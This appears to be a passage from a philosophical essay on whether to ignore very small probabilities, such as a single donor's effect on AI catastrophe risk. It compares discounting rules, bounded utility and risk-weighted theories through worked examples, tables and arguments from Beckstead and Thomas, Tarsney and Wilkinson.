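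It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, animals and intelligent aliens, and she accepts that on this view the right choice for one person can depend on decisions made in a distant galaxy. A consequentialist might object that Shivani controls only her own $10,000, so the chance that she and thousands of strangers make a difference together is not a feature of any of her options.

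Kosonen mentions several possible answers. People may have reasons to do their part in what a group ought to do, or to follow rules that work out well when everyone accepts them. Shivani's choice may also be evidence of what other donors will choose, though this helps only if they are similar enough to her.

*In Defense of Timidity* argues instead that discounting excuses individuals but not affluent societies, whose contributions can be large enough to exceed any reasonable threshold. That is easier to accept where a government can act for everyone, because it could order the defence systems to fire, or tax people to pay for them, even if no operator had a reason to fire alone. Without such a government, excusing each individual means that nobody stops the asteroid.

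### Flying, voting and crossing the road

Everyday safety work is a more familiar test of whether people should ignore small contributions. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis argues that people routinely manage risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million and consider this prudent. He suggests one in a million as a very conservative threshold, and says nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging for probabilities above it. He leaves open what to do about much smaller probabilities, such as 10⁻⁶⁰.

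Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and he puts the chance that an engine failure leads to a fatal crash at less than one in a million flights. Airlines still use planes that can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Each precaution removes only part of an already tiny risk. If a pilot skipped a training session or an inspector checked a bridge carelessly, there would probably be no accident. But few people would say that pilots who train and inspectors who take care are giving in to Pascal's mugging.

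This is good evidence that a small individual effect can be worth having, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so a routine that prevents one crash in every million flights will almost certainly save lives before long, and investigators can check this by counting crashes. The AI programme in the example gets one attempt, and even with every contribution in place, there is a 99.95% chance that it makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens.

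Voting is closer in this respect, since an election is also a single event that one vote either decides or doesn't. Lewis cites an estimate that the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, the chance is below one in a million. The AI contributor's chance of 1 in 20 million is about that of a voter in an electorate of between 20 million and 200 million. Someone who votes in such an election because the better party would improve millions of lives is acting on a probability of this size.

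But many people vote for other reasons, such as civic duty, and voting takes about an hour rather than $100,000. So we can't conclude from millions of people voting that they accept long odds when the cost is high.

Asteroid defence is a one-off and expensive. Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that somebody is working on it. He allows that those people might do more good elsewhere, but says this would be because their work fails an ordinary expected-value calculation, not because acting on small probabilities is wrong in principle.

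Lewis also sees a difficulty with his own test. By his rough estimate, crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of injury, but doing so every day for 80 years carries about a one in five risk. By choosing how many crossings to count together, a person can put the same habit above or below almost any threshold. He therefore revises his test to ask whether a risk reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping it. The AI contribution falls below that threshold alone but reaches it as part of the programme, so the result depends on what makes a grouping reasonable.

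### Helmets and seat belts

Greaves and MacAskill make a similar comparison with helmets and seat belts. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or a belt. Their lower estimate of the chance that society would prevent a catastrophe by spending $1 billion on AI safety is ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000. They admit that the comparison is less helpful for an individual donor, whose $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The closest everyday example they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason.

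*Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice, whereas fanaticism means giving up a great deal for a tiny chance. Buckling up is more like picking a free lottery ticket off the ground. The post also points out that the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. A driver who judged each mile separately might never buckle up, even though they would wear a belt for a 500-mile journey. It makes more sense to treat each use of the belt as part of a policy against the lifetime risk, which is not tiny.

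The stakes also differ. A helmet can save at most the rider's own life, and wearing one is justified without an enormous payoff. Suppose a driver values their life at $10 million and a seat belt removes a third of a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a journey. Wearing the belt is then worth about $3 for that journey, which is enough to justify the slight inconvenience.

The AI contributor has to give up $100,000, which could save about 25 people at $4,000 each. With a 5 in 100 million chance of success, the contribution does as much good in expectation only if at least 500 million lives are at stake (25 ÷ 0.00000005). That payoff is very large, but well below the world's present population. Shivani's 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8 billion people saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, compared with 2.5 lives from the nets. She has to count future people to prefer AI safety, because it matches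 the nets only if at least 25 billion lives are at stake.

The objection to the helmet comparison can also help the donor. If drivers should add up all their journeys, perhaps donors should add up all their donations. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this and treats a $10 gift as part of a much larger effort by humanity. A reader replied that drivers control their own future journeys, while a typical donor has little influence over what the rest of humanity spends. That seems right about what each person controls. Donors can still add up their own lifetime giving, but ten $10,000 donations would give Shivani only a 1 in a billion chance.

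Another reader imagined all 8 billion people accepting a one-in-a-million risk of something awful to avoid a trivial inconvenience. About 8,000 of them would suffer the awful outcome. The post's author was inclined to say that everyone had chosen rationally and the 8,000 were unlucky, but was more willing to add up the risks across people if each person's inconvenience would protect someone else. Donors to AI safety are mostly trying to protect other people, so this exception would apply to them.

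### What a government should compare

A government deciding whether to fund the programme doesn't have to settle any of this. It chooses for all 10,000 contributors at once, so the relevant probability is 5 in 10,000. The same applies to a foundation that can pay the whole $1 billion. The probability for a single donor is relevant to what that donor should do with $100,000, but it isn't a reason for the government to reject the programme.

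The government could still make the same mistake as the donor by applying a threshold to each grant. A civil servant who checked every $100,000 grant against a threshold of one in a million would reject all 10,000 of them, cancelling a programme the minister had approved under the same rule. A discounting rule for public spending therefore has to specify the level at which officials apply it.

One person's effect on systemic harms shrinks in the same way. Suppose a national campaign for a law against discriminatory hiring software raises the chance that the law passes by 5 percentage points. If a million supporters contribute equally, each one raises it by 5 in 100 million, the same as the AI contributor's figure. A discounter who ignores the AI contribution because its probability is so small must also ignore the campaign contribution. The same applies to one person's efforts to prevent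 democratic decline or break up concentrated power, when success depends on an election or a court ruling.

People can do some work on systemic harms piece by piece. A lawyer who represents applicants wrongly rejected by hiring software can help some of them whatever other lawyers do, and a retraining course can help one laid-off worker at a time. Individuals have fewer such opportunities to prevent extinction, because it either happens or doesn't. Still, some defences against catastrophe also help people in the meantime, as when a hospital repairs a security flaw that an ordinary criminal could have used.

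A critic who weighs one donor's 5 in 100 million chance of averting an AI catastrophe against everything society could do about discrimination is comparing different levels of action. A government should compare the AI programme with an anti-discrimination programme of similar cost, and a donor should compare what the same $100,000 would do for each cause.

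## Choosing a rule for ignoring small probabilities

A critic who has settled which probability they mean still needs a rule for ignoring it. Philosophers have worked out several, and the rules disagree in cases that matter here. Two choices help to show how:

- The long shot: save 1,000 people for certain, or take a 1 in 10¹² chance of saving 10²⁴.
- The 1% gamble: save one million people for certain, or take a 1% chance of saving 800 million, about a tenth of everyone alive.

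Someone who maximizes expected value takes both gambles. The long shot has an expected value of 10⁻¹² × 10²⁴ = 10¹² lives, and the 1% gamble has an expected value of 0.01 × 800 million = 8 million lives. Anyone who objects to Pascal's mugging will probably want to refuse the long shot. The 1% gamble is a harder case, because a cautious person might well prefer to save the million, but hardly anyone would say that a 1% chance is small enough to ignore.

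The calculations below use a discounting threshold of one in a million unless they give another.

### Simple discounting

In a 1714 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very improbable cases, even when they add a great deal to the expected value. Philosophers usually discuss the idea as an answer to the St. Petersburg game, which Bernoulli also devised. In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if the first heads comes on flip n. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8 and so on), so the expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. A player who ignores outcomes less probable than one in a million counts only games that end within 19 flips and values the game at about $19.

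The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting. He thinks people ought to discount small probabilities. Nicholas Smith, who defended a similar view in 2014, thinks only that they may. Kosonen calls the simplest version "naive discounting", and it has four steps:

1. List an option's possible outcomes and their probabilities.
2. Strike out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
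3. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected value from what is left.

In the long shot, a simple discounter ignores the chance of winning, so they value the gamble at nothing and save the 1,000. In the 1% gamble, they ignore nothing, value the gamble at the usual 8 million, and take it.

### Dividing an outcome until it disappears

The first step is a problem because the length of the list depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Kosonen, for example, treats extinction by asteroid on 4 January 2055 between 13:00 and 14:00 as one outcome, between 14:00 and 15:00 as another, and so on.

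Suppose there is a 3% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 60,000 hours, or just under seven years. The chance for any particular hour is 0.03 ÷ 60,000, or 1 in 2 million, which is below the threshold of 1 in a million. A simple discounter who lists the hours separately therefore ignores all 60,000 and plans as if extinction were impossible. If they list the same danger as one outcome, its probability is 30,000 times the threshold, so they take it into account.

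Good outcomes can disappear in the same way. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. If N is 10 million, the average payout is about $5 million and the worst possible result is losing a dollar. But each result has a probability of only about 1 in 10 million, so a simple discounter ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate. Lowering the threshold would solve the problem for this game but not for every game. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2020) describes a prize of extra happy life whose length is a random real number between zero and one year. Each exact length has probability zero, so it falls below any positive threshold.

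One repair is to treat outcomes as the same whenever they are equally good. This merges outcomes that differ only in irrelevant details, but extinction at different hours still counts as different outcomes, because each additional hour of human life has some value and so makes later extinction slightly better. Kosonen thinks it would be absurd to ignore extinction on these grounds, since the total risk could be as high as you like.

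Tarsney mentions two more repairs. One is to ignore any outcome that is many times less probable than the most probable one. With a threshold of a million times, this rule still excludes the 3% risk, because survival, at 97%, is 1.94 million times as probable as extinction in any given hour. Dividing survival into 60,000 versions as well makes the risk count again.

The other is to discard the least probable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. This works much better, since it removes just two of the 60,000 hours. But what it discards still depends on how the outcomes are described. Someone could keep a 1 in 2 million risk of extinction in the calculation by describing survival in so much detail that every version of it was even less probable.

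### Tail discounting

Tail discounting avoids the problem by ordering an option's outcomes from worst to best. It then ignores a slice of probability at each end and calculates the expected value of the middle. In Beckstead and Thomas's version, the ignored ends still break ties, so a tiny chance of a prize is better than no chance.

Kosonen illustrates the slices with a ticket that has a 49% chance of paying nothing, a 50% chance of paying $10 and a 1% chance of paying $100. The threshold is 3%. Removing 3 percentage points from the bottom leaves a 46-point chance of nothing. Removing 3 from the top eliminates the chance of $100 and 2 points of the chance of $10, which leaves a 48-point chance of $10. The middle contains 94 points, so the ticket is worth (48 ÷ 94) × $10, or about $5.11.

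The long shot's entire chance of winning lies in the top one-in-a-million slice of outcomes, which a tail discounter ignores. They therefore value the gamble at zero and save the 1,000. The 1% gamble loses only a tiny part of its chance of winning and is still worth about 7,999,216 lives, so they take it.

Dividing the 3% risk now makes almost no difference. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, the 60,000 hours are next to each other at the worst end of the line. Trimming a probability of one in a million from that end removes two of them and leaves a risk of 2.9999%. Dividing the risk into minutes instead of hours would leave the same total.

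But tail discounting is less useful to a critic of AI safety than it looks, because it depends on where an outcome ranks from worst to best as well as on its probability. Kosonen points out that some possible futures, full of suffering, would be worse than extinction. If such futures had a 1% chance, they would fill the ignored bottom tail, and even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would lie above it and count in full. For the same reason, someone who already has a reasonable chance of an outcome as good as the mugger's promise cannot ignore the promise as an extreme, so a version of the mugging still works.

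Tail discounting also doesn't discount small changes to a substantial risk, such as the single contributor's tiny cut in a 5% risk of catastrophe. It removes the same amount of probability from the tails with or without the contribution, so the difference between the two options remains. Tarsney concludes that tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value for a choice about slightly lowering a 50% risk of extinction.

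### Quantile discounting

Tarsney therefore constructs a rule, quantile discounting, that does ignore such changes, though he does not endorse it. It also begins by ordering each option's outcomes from worst to best. A quantile is a position in that order. For example, 5% of the probability lies at or below the 5% quantile.

The quantile discounter then compares two options position by position and adds up the stretches over which each has the better outcome. If the first is better only over a stretch no wider than the threshold, and the second is better over a sufficiently wide stretch (say, at least half the line), the discounter chooses the second, no matter how much better the first is on its narrow stretch.

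Suppose the contributor can spend $100,000 on AI safety or on mosquito nets that would save 25 people whatever happens with AI.

| Position in the line | Nets | AI safety | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 4.999995% | Catastrophe, but 25 people saved from malaria | Catastrophe | Nets |
| Next 0.000005% | Catastrophe, but 25 people saved from malaria | No catastrophe | AI safety |
| Top 95% | No catastrophe and 25 people saved from malaria | No catastrophe | Nets |

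AI safety does better than the nets only over a probability range of 5 in 100 million. That is well below the threshold, so a quantile discounter buys the nets no matter how many people the catastrophe would kill. The rule gives no reason to dismiss the national programme, because its effect is 500 times the threshold.

In the long shot, the gamble does better only in the top 10⁻¹² of the line, so a quantile discounter saves the 1,000. The 1% gamble does better in the top 1%, which is far more than the threshold, so quantile discounting alone doesn't settle the choice. Tarsney leaves open how best to combine quantile discounting with a general rule, but someone who then uses expected value will gamble. Dividing a 3% risk into hours doesn't change the result, because the hours still make up one stretch of 3%.

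Quantile discounting most closely matches the critic's view that a donation changes the risk too little to matter, but it can lead to cyclic preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of Nicolausian discounting produces either cyclic preferences or verdicts much like the fanatic's.

### Bounded utility

Bounded utility limits how much utility an outcome can have, without changing its probability. The standard axioms of expected utility theory imply such a bound. Usually utility approaches the bound but never reaches it, so more lives are always at least slightly better. Tarsney also describes a hard cap, under which every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives has the same, maximum utility. He doesn't find the cap plausible, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

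If only the people saved matter, the long shot's 10²⁴ lives count as 10¹². The gamble is then worth 10⁻¹² × 10¹² = 1 life, so someone using the cap saves the 1,000. The 800 million lives in the 1% gamble count in full because they are below the cap, so that gamble is still worth 8 million lives.

Bounded utility avoids the problem of dividing outcomes, because 60,000 small probabilities of extinction still add up to 3%. For the same reason, someone relying on it can't call a probability too small to count. They have to say that beyond some point, additional lives hardly matter or don't matter at all. If the cap is a trillion lives, for example, saving a trillion people for certain is better than a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number.

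A cap may not favour sure benefits in practice, either. Tarsney's applies to the whole outcome, including everyone who would live anyway. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live if humanity survives, and return to the contributor's choice between AI safety and nets:

- AI safety has a 5 in 100 million chance of securing a future that counts as 10¹² lives, so it is worth about 50,000.
- The nets add nothing if humanity survives, because the future is already above the cap. They count only in the 5% of cases where catastrophe strikes, so they are worth 0.05 × 25 = 1.25.

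With the cap, AI safety is ahead by a factor of 40,000. Without it, AI safety would be worth 5 million lives against 25, a factor of 200,000. The cap stops this advantage from growing as estimates of the future population rise, but doesn't come close to reversing it. Tarsney argues more generally that when the future is likely to be very good, someone with bounded utility will often prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to a sure improvement.

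### Risk-weighted expected utility

Another suggestion is to be more cautious. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of an option. Beckstead and Thomas write the value of an option as the sum, over every possible outcome x, of

> [r(probability of x or better) − r(probability of better than x)] × utility of x

The function r expresses a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a gamble that yields a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise, the formula reduces to r(p) multiplied by the utility of the prize.

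A risk-averse person might weight probabilities by r(p) = p². If utility equals the number of lives saved, a 10⁻¹² chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is then worth 10⁻²⁴ × 10²⁴ = 1 life, and a 1% chance of saving 800 million is worth 0.0001 × 800 million = 80,000. This person would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take the long shot, though they would take the 1% gamble over either. But they are still a fanatic, because raising the long shot's prize to 10²⁸ lives makes it worth 10,000, which is more than the certain 1,000. As Beckstead and Thomas explain, risk-weighting avoids fanaticism only if utility is also bounded or r is far more extreme.

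Changing the exponent doesn't help, because refusing the original long shot requires a power of p above 1.75, and accepting the 1% gamble requires one below about 1.45.

When the unlikely event is a disaster, caution instead increases its weight. With r(p) = p², a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe gets a weight of 0.95² = 0.9025. The remaining 0.0975 goes to the catastrophe, almost twice its actual probability of 5%.

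The value of "a 1% chance of saving 800 million people" depends on how likely they are to survive without help. If they will all die unless a rescue with a 1% chance of success works, the risk-averse person values the attempt at 0.01² × 800 million, or 80,000 lives. If they instead face a 1% risk of death that a policy would remove, the same person values the policy at (1 − 0.99²) × 800 million, or about 15.9 million lives. Reducing the risk of extinction is more like the second case, as long as humanity will probably survive anyway, so appealing to risk aversion strengthens the argument for prevention.

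The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to the exact setting. The last column of this table gives the settings at which someone refuses the long shot but takes the 1% gamble.

| Rule | Value of the long shot (against 1,000 lives) | Value of the 1% gamble (against 1 million) | Settings that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10¹² | 8 million | None; accepts both |
| Simple discounting | 0 | 8 million | Thresholds from just above 10⁻¹² to 1% |
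| Tail discounting | 0 | About 8 million | Thresholds from about 10⁻¹² to almost 0.9% |
| Quantile discounting, then expected value | Loses to the sure option | 8 million | Thresholds from 10⁻¹² to just below 1% |
| Bounded utility, hard cap at 10¹² lives | 1 | 8 million | Caps between 100 million and 10¹⁵ lives |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 1 | 80,000 | No power of p |

### The thresholds people have proposed

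The settings that separate the two gambles span ten orders of magnitude, and the proposed thresholds span even more. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. Kosonen reports that he took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He thought nobody would worry about that difference.

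In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel called one in a million negligible on the human scale. Regulators often use the same figure for risks they call *de minimis*, or too small to bother with, but they don't all apply it to the same period. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it for an individual's risk of death in a year, which adds up to about 80 in a million over 80 years. The US Food and Drug Administration uses it for the added lifetime risk of cancer from residues of certain animal drugs in food. Tarsney notes that writers on *de minimis* risk tend to treat ignoring such risks as a rule of thumb for policymakers, not as a basic principle of rationality.

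Monton's threshold is far lower, at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He regards the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row as negligible.

| Proposal | Threshold | Whose risk, and over what period | Would it exclude the long shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | One man aged 56, one day | Yes |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | One man's extra risk from being ten years older, one day | Yes |
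| Borel | 1 in a million | An individual in everyday life | Yes |
| Health and Safety Executive | 1 in a million | An individual, one year | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration | 1 in a million | An individual's added cancer risk, a lifetime | Yes |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Nobody's; based on coin flips | No |

Under Monton's threshold, Pascal could ignore Bostrom's mugger, whom he gave a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his word. But the long shot's probability, 1 in 10¹², is about 2,000 times the threshold, so someone using Monton's figure would take the gamble and let the 1,000 people die. Any fixed threshold has this weakness. Kosonen observes that if utility is unbounded, a chance just above the threshold can outweigh any sure good, and such a gamble hardly seems more reasonable than one just below it. A vague threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

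The period a threshold covers matters as much as the probability. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a day is about 3.6% a year. Buffon's 56-year-old could sensibly ignore the chance of dying today and still make a will. If he ignored a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, he would be ignoring a daily risk about 365 times smaller than the one Buffon had in mind. Applying a threshold for one man's risk over a day to everyone's risk over a century requires an argument that the period makes no difference.

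Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. He would call a threshold of one half irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but he lets each person choose a threshold between the two. Kosonen finds this easier to accept for personal preferences than for ethical questions about which prospects are better. A subjective threshold is also awkward for a government, which has to choose one threshold for people who would choose different ones.

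Some writers have looked for a threshold that isn't just a matter of taste. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considers multiplying a probability by the number of such gambles a person can take in a lifetime, and ignoring it if the result is below 1. This test would exclude far too much, since someone could ignore a 10% chance that came up only once, or the bullet in a single round of Russian roulette. The essay also considers a much lower threshold, such as 0.001, but raises the concern that choosing the number by one's aversion to risk brings the stakes back into the decision.

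*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* discusses an approach based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. People are very uncertain how much value the world will contain whatever they do. A tiny chance of a huge payoff can be too small, relative to this background uncertainty, for the gamble to dominate the safe option, and refusing the gamble is then permissible. How small the chance has to be depends on the shape of the uncertainty, so the approach doesn't set a single probability threshold for every decision.

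It may also matter where a small probability comes from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* observes that the standard examples mix objective chances, such as coin flips, with subjective probabilities. A person may know a probability only with limited precision. That could be a reason to round down a guess at the probability that a mugger has magic powers, but it is no reason to round down the chance of 50 tails in a row, which anyone can calculate exactly.

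A reader of *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, recalls believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. The reader might have put great effort into not moving if they hadn't learned to ignore such possibilities. But the child's probability estimate was wrong, and a better grasp of physics would have corrected it without any threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

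If people's behaviour set the threshold, it might be much higher than any in the table. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, tested Bernoulli's idea by varying the maximum length of the St. Petersburg game. People would pay no more for versions that allowed more than six tails in a row, as if they ignored chances of 1 in 64 or less. A threshold of 1 in 64, about 1.6%, would exclude the 1% gamble. But they were bidding to win money, and they might not ignore a 1 in 64 chance of dying.

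### What a threshold above 4% would mean in medicine

A critic who dismisses a 4% risk of catastrophe as too small needs a threshold above 4%, which is more than 400 times Buffon's. If they chose 5% and applied it to their own medical care, they would have to ignore a 4% risk of dying from an operation.

A surgeon offers to fix a mildly sore knee with an operation that has a 4% risk of death. The discounter treats the risk as zero and accepts. Then the surgeon mentions another operation that works equally well, has a 0.04% risk of death and leaves a slightly larger scar. The discounter ignores both risks and chooses the first operation for its smaller scar. If 1,000 patients reasoned this way, about 40 would die, whereas the safer operation would probably kill none of them.

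Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes how people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. The knee patient, for example, would be as willing to accept a 4% risk of death as a 4% risk of a rash.

Decisions about medical tests and treatments would change too. A patient with a 4% chance of cancer would refuse even a slightly unpleasant test. England's guidelines on suspected cancer generally recommend urgent investigation when symptoms suggest a risk of about 3% or more. A dying patient would turn down a drug with a 4% chance of curing them if it caused a week of nausea. And after 17 operations, each with a 4% risk of death, a patient would be more likely dead than alive.

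Tail and quantile discounting both still favor the riskier operation for the knee patient. Death is the worst outcome of the operation, so a 4% chance of it falls entirely within the bottom 5% that a tail discounter ignores. For a quantile discounter, the safer operation has the better outcome over less than 4% of the quantile range, while the riskier one is better over 96% of it because it leaves a smaller scar.

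The critic could use different thresholds for different decisions, and Smith allows that the right threshold may vary with the situation. But a critic who ignores a 4% chance of extinction and takes seriously a 4% chance of dying on the operating table is applying the higher threshold to the larger loss. They need a reason other than the size of the loss to treat the cases differently. The obvious reason is that surgeons have records of similar operations and forecasters of extinction have nothing comparable, but that objection would apply equally to an estimate of 40%.

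## Testing whether the rule can be defended

A rule for ignoring small probabilities can give a sensible answer about Pascal's mugger but very bad answers in other cases. Philosophers test these rules by working out what else they would require someone to choose. Discounting small probabilities turns out to have awkward implications, but so does refusing to discount them.

### The devil's tickets

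Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying woman to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years with a 99.8% chance, 1,000 years with a 99.7% chance, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by a thousandth of its current level. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10 to the power of 50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and she dies that night.

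Each swap looked like a good deal, but together they cost her a year of life for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness (nearly the same as fanaticism): a large enough prize can justify any long shot.
- Timidity: at some point, no increase in a prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
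- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always name a prize big enough to make the next small drop in probability worthwhile. If the theory is also transitive, it ranks the last ticket in a series of such swaps above the first, however long the series and however unlikely the last ticket is to win, so the theory is reckless.

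Probability discounters are timid, but this may not help the woman much. If she values every happy year equally and ignores chances below one in a million, she stops after about 13,800 swaps, when her chance of surviving the night has fallen to about one in a million. With a threshold of 5%, she still makes nearly 3,000 swaps.

### What each feature costs

Someone with non-transitive preferences can like each ticket better than the one before and still like the first better than the last. The devil could charge a penny for each swap, charge again to give back the original ticket, and start over. Beckstead and Thomas don't favor rejecting transitivity, though they think it is fair to become more confident in that option after seeing the alternatives.

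A reckless person values the St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, including every prize the game can pay, so whatever they won, they would rather give it back and play again. They also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build an excellent utopia, but if they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to searching for infinite value, even as they became more and more certain that the search would fail.

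For now, helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value, so a reckless person might behave quite normally. But their reasons would be strange. For example, their main reason not to smoke might be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite happiness.

A raffle based on one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples illustrates the problem with timidity. A charity has a 1.005 in a million chance of winning a raffle that would pay to save 1,000 lives. An engineer suggests a change that, if the charity wins, would have a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of misfiring and saving only 999. Almost anyone would accept the change. A discounter with a threshold of one in a million rejects it, because the chance of saving 10,000 is only 0.995 in a million. They give up a chance of saving 9,000 more lives to avoid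 a much smaller chance of saving one fewer.

The same rule is harder to defend when it is applied to losses. Suppose a discounter must accept either a 0.9 in a million chance of human extinction or a 1.1 in a million chance that one person sprains an ankle. They ignore the first chance but not the second, so they choose the risk of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about terrible outcomes especially implausible, and a critic must rely on it to dismiss an AI catastrophe.

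Doubts about which theory is right can also make a timid person reckless. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a timid theory and 1% confident in a reckless one, and weighs the two theories as they would weigh possible outcomes. The reckless theory puts no limit on utility, so if the prize is large enough, that 1% determines their choice. Beckstead and Thomas think this may be a reason not to handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility. One alternative is to act on whichever theory seems most likely.

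### Wilkinson's argument from scale

A discounter could refuse one of the devil's swaps. Wilkinson (2022) admits in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that this may seem a small sacrifice for avoiding fanaticism, so he adds an argument that doesn't depend on finding each swap attractive. It uses a principle he calls scale independence: if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Wilkinson assumes that each additional life is worth as much as the last, so he sees no reason for a ranking to change when thousands of lives become millions.

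Bounded utility violates this principle. With a hard cap at a trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people is worth 1,000 lives, which is better than saving 10 for certain. If both payoffs are multiplied by 1,000, the ranking reverses. The gamble now offers a quadrillion lives, but they still count as a trillion, so it is still worth 1,000, while the sure option saves 10,000.

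Discounting rules can respect scale independence, but only by being sensitive to tiny differences in probability. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1.0000001 in a million chance of saving one life beats a 0.9999999 in a million chance of saving any number of people. Wilkinson finds this absurd. It is also impractical, because nobody can estimate a research project's chance of success that precisely. Near the threshold, a discounter couldn't tell whether a project was worth an enormous amount or nothing.

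The best reply is that the threshold is vague. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) compares it to the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, no small drop in probability seems to make a chance negligible, but some chances are clearly negligible and others clearly aren't. Barrett thinks this explains why each of the devil's swaps looks attractive even though the whole series does not.

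*In Defense of Timidity* offers a more detailed version, in which a threshold of, for example, one in a trillion can move between one in a billion and one in a quadrillion, depending on the options. A discounter might lower the threshold, for instance, when a prize with a probability just below it has a far greater expected value than one just above it, or when two similar prizes have probabilities narrowly on opposite sides of it.

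This would prevent many of the odd results close to one in a trillion. But a probability just under one in a quadrillion would still never count, so the same problem arises at the bottom of the range unless that limit is vague too. Vagueness is also a bigger problem for officials than for philosophers, because an official has to approve or reject a grant even when its chance of success is neither clearly negligible nor clearly significant.

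Smith has tried to justify a threshold by arguing that everyone may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Since people can't calculate with perfect precision, he says, a practical rule has to allow a margin of error, so they may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the new threshold would need its own margin of error, and so would the next. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may ignore anything below two in a million, then three, until they may ignore everything.

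### Lives that nobody can affect

Wilkinson's next argument concerns people whom the choice doesn't affect. A donor deciding between two charities shouldn't need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt, but Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism will sometimes need to. Barrett illustrates the problem with five equally likely states. The gamble saves 1,000 lives in one of them, and the sure option saves one life in each. The number of people in a distant galaxy also varies from state to state, though the donor can't change it.

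| Lives | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gamble plus galaxy | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Someone who ignores chances of 20% or less prefers the sure option. But when the distant galaxy is included, the gamble gives an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 lives, and the sure option an equal chance of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The gamble now stochastically dominates the sure option, so almost every theory of choice ranks it higher, and including the galaxy has reversed the decision. Barrett uses 20% only to keep the table small. The same construction works for any threshold with enough columns.

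Wilkinson describes an even odder case, in which the donor is unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilization and gives enough weight to extreme possibilities. The donor may then have to prefer the gamble, even though they know that years of archaeology would lead them to prefer the sure option whatever they found.

Russell's response is that fanatics can't keep both of the principles behind this argument either. One is stochastic dominance. The other, separability, says that adding the same thing to two options shouldn't change which is better. Barrett explains the conflict with two games. A pointer lands left or right with equal probability:

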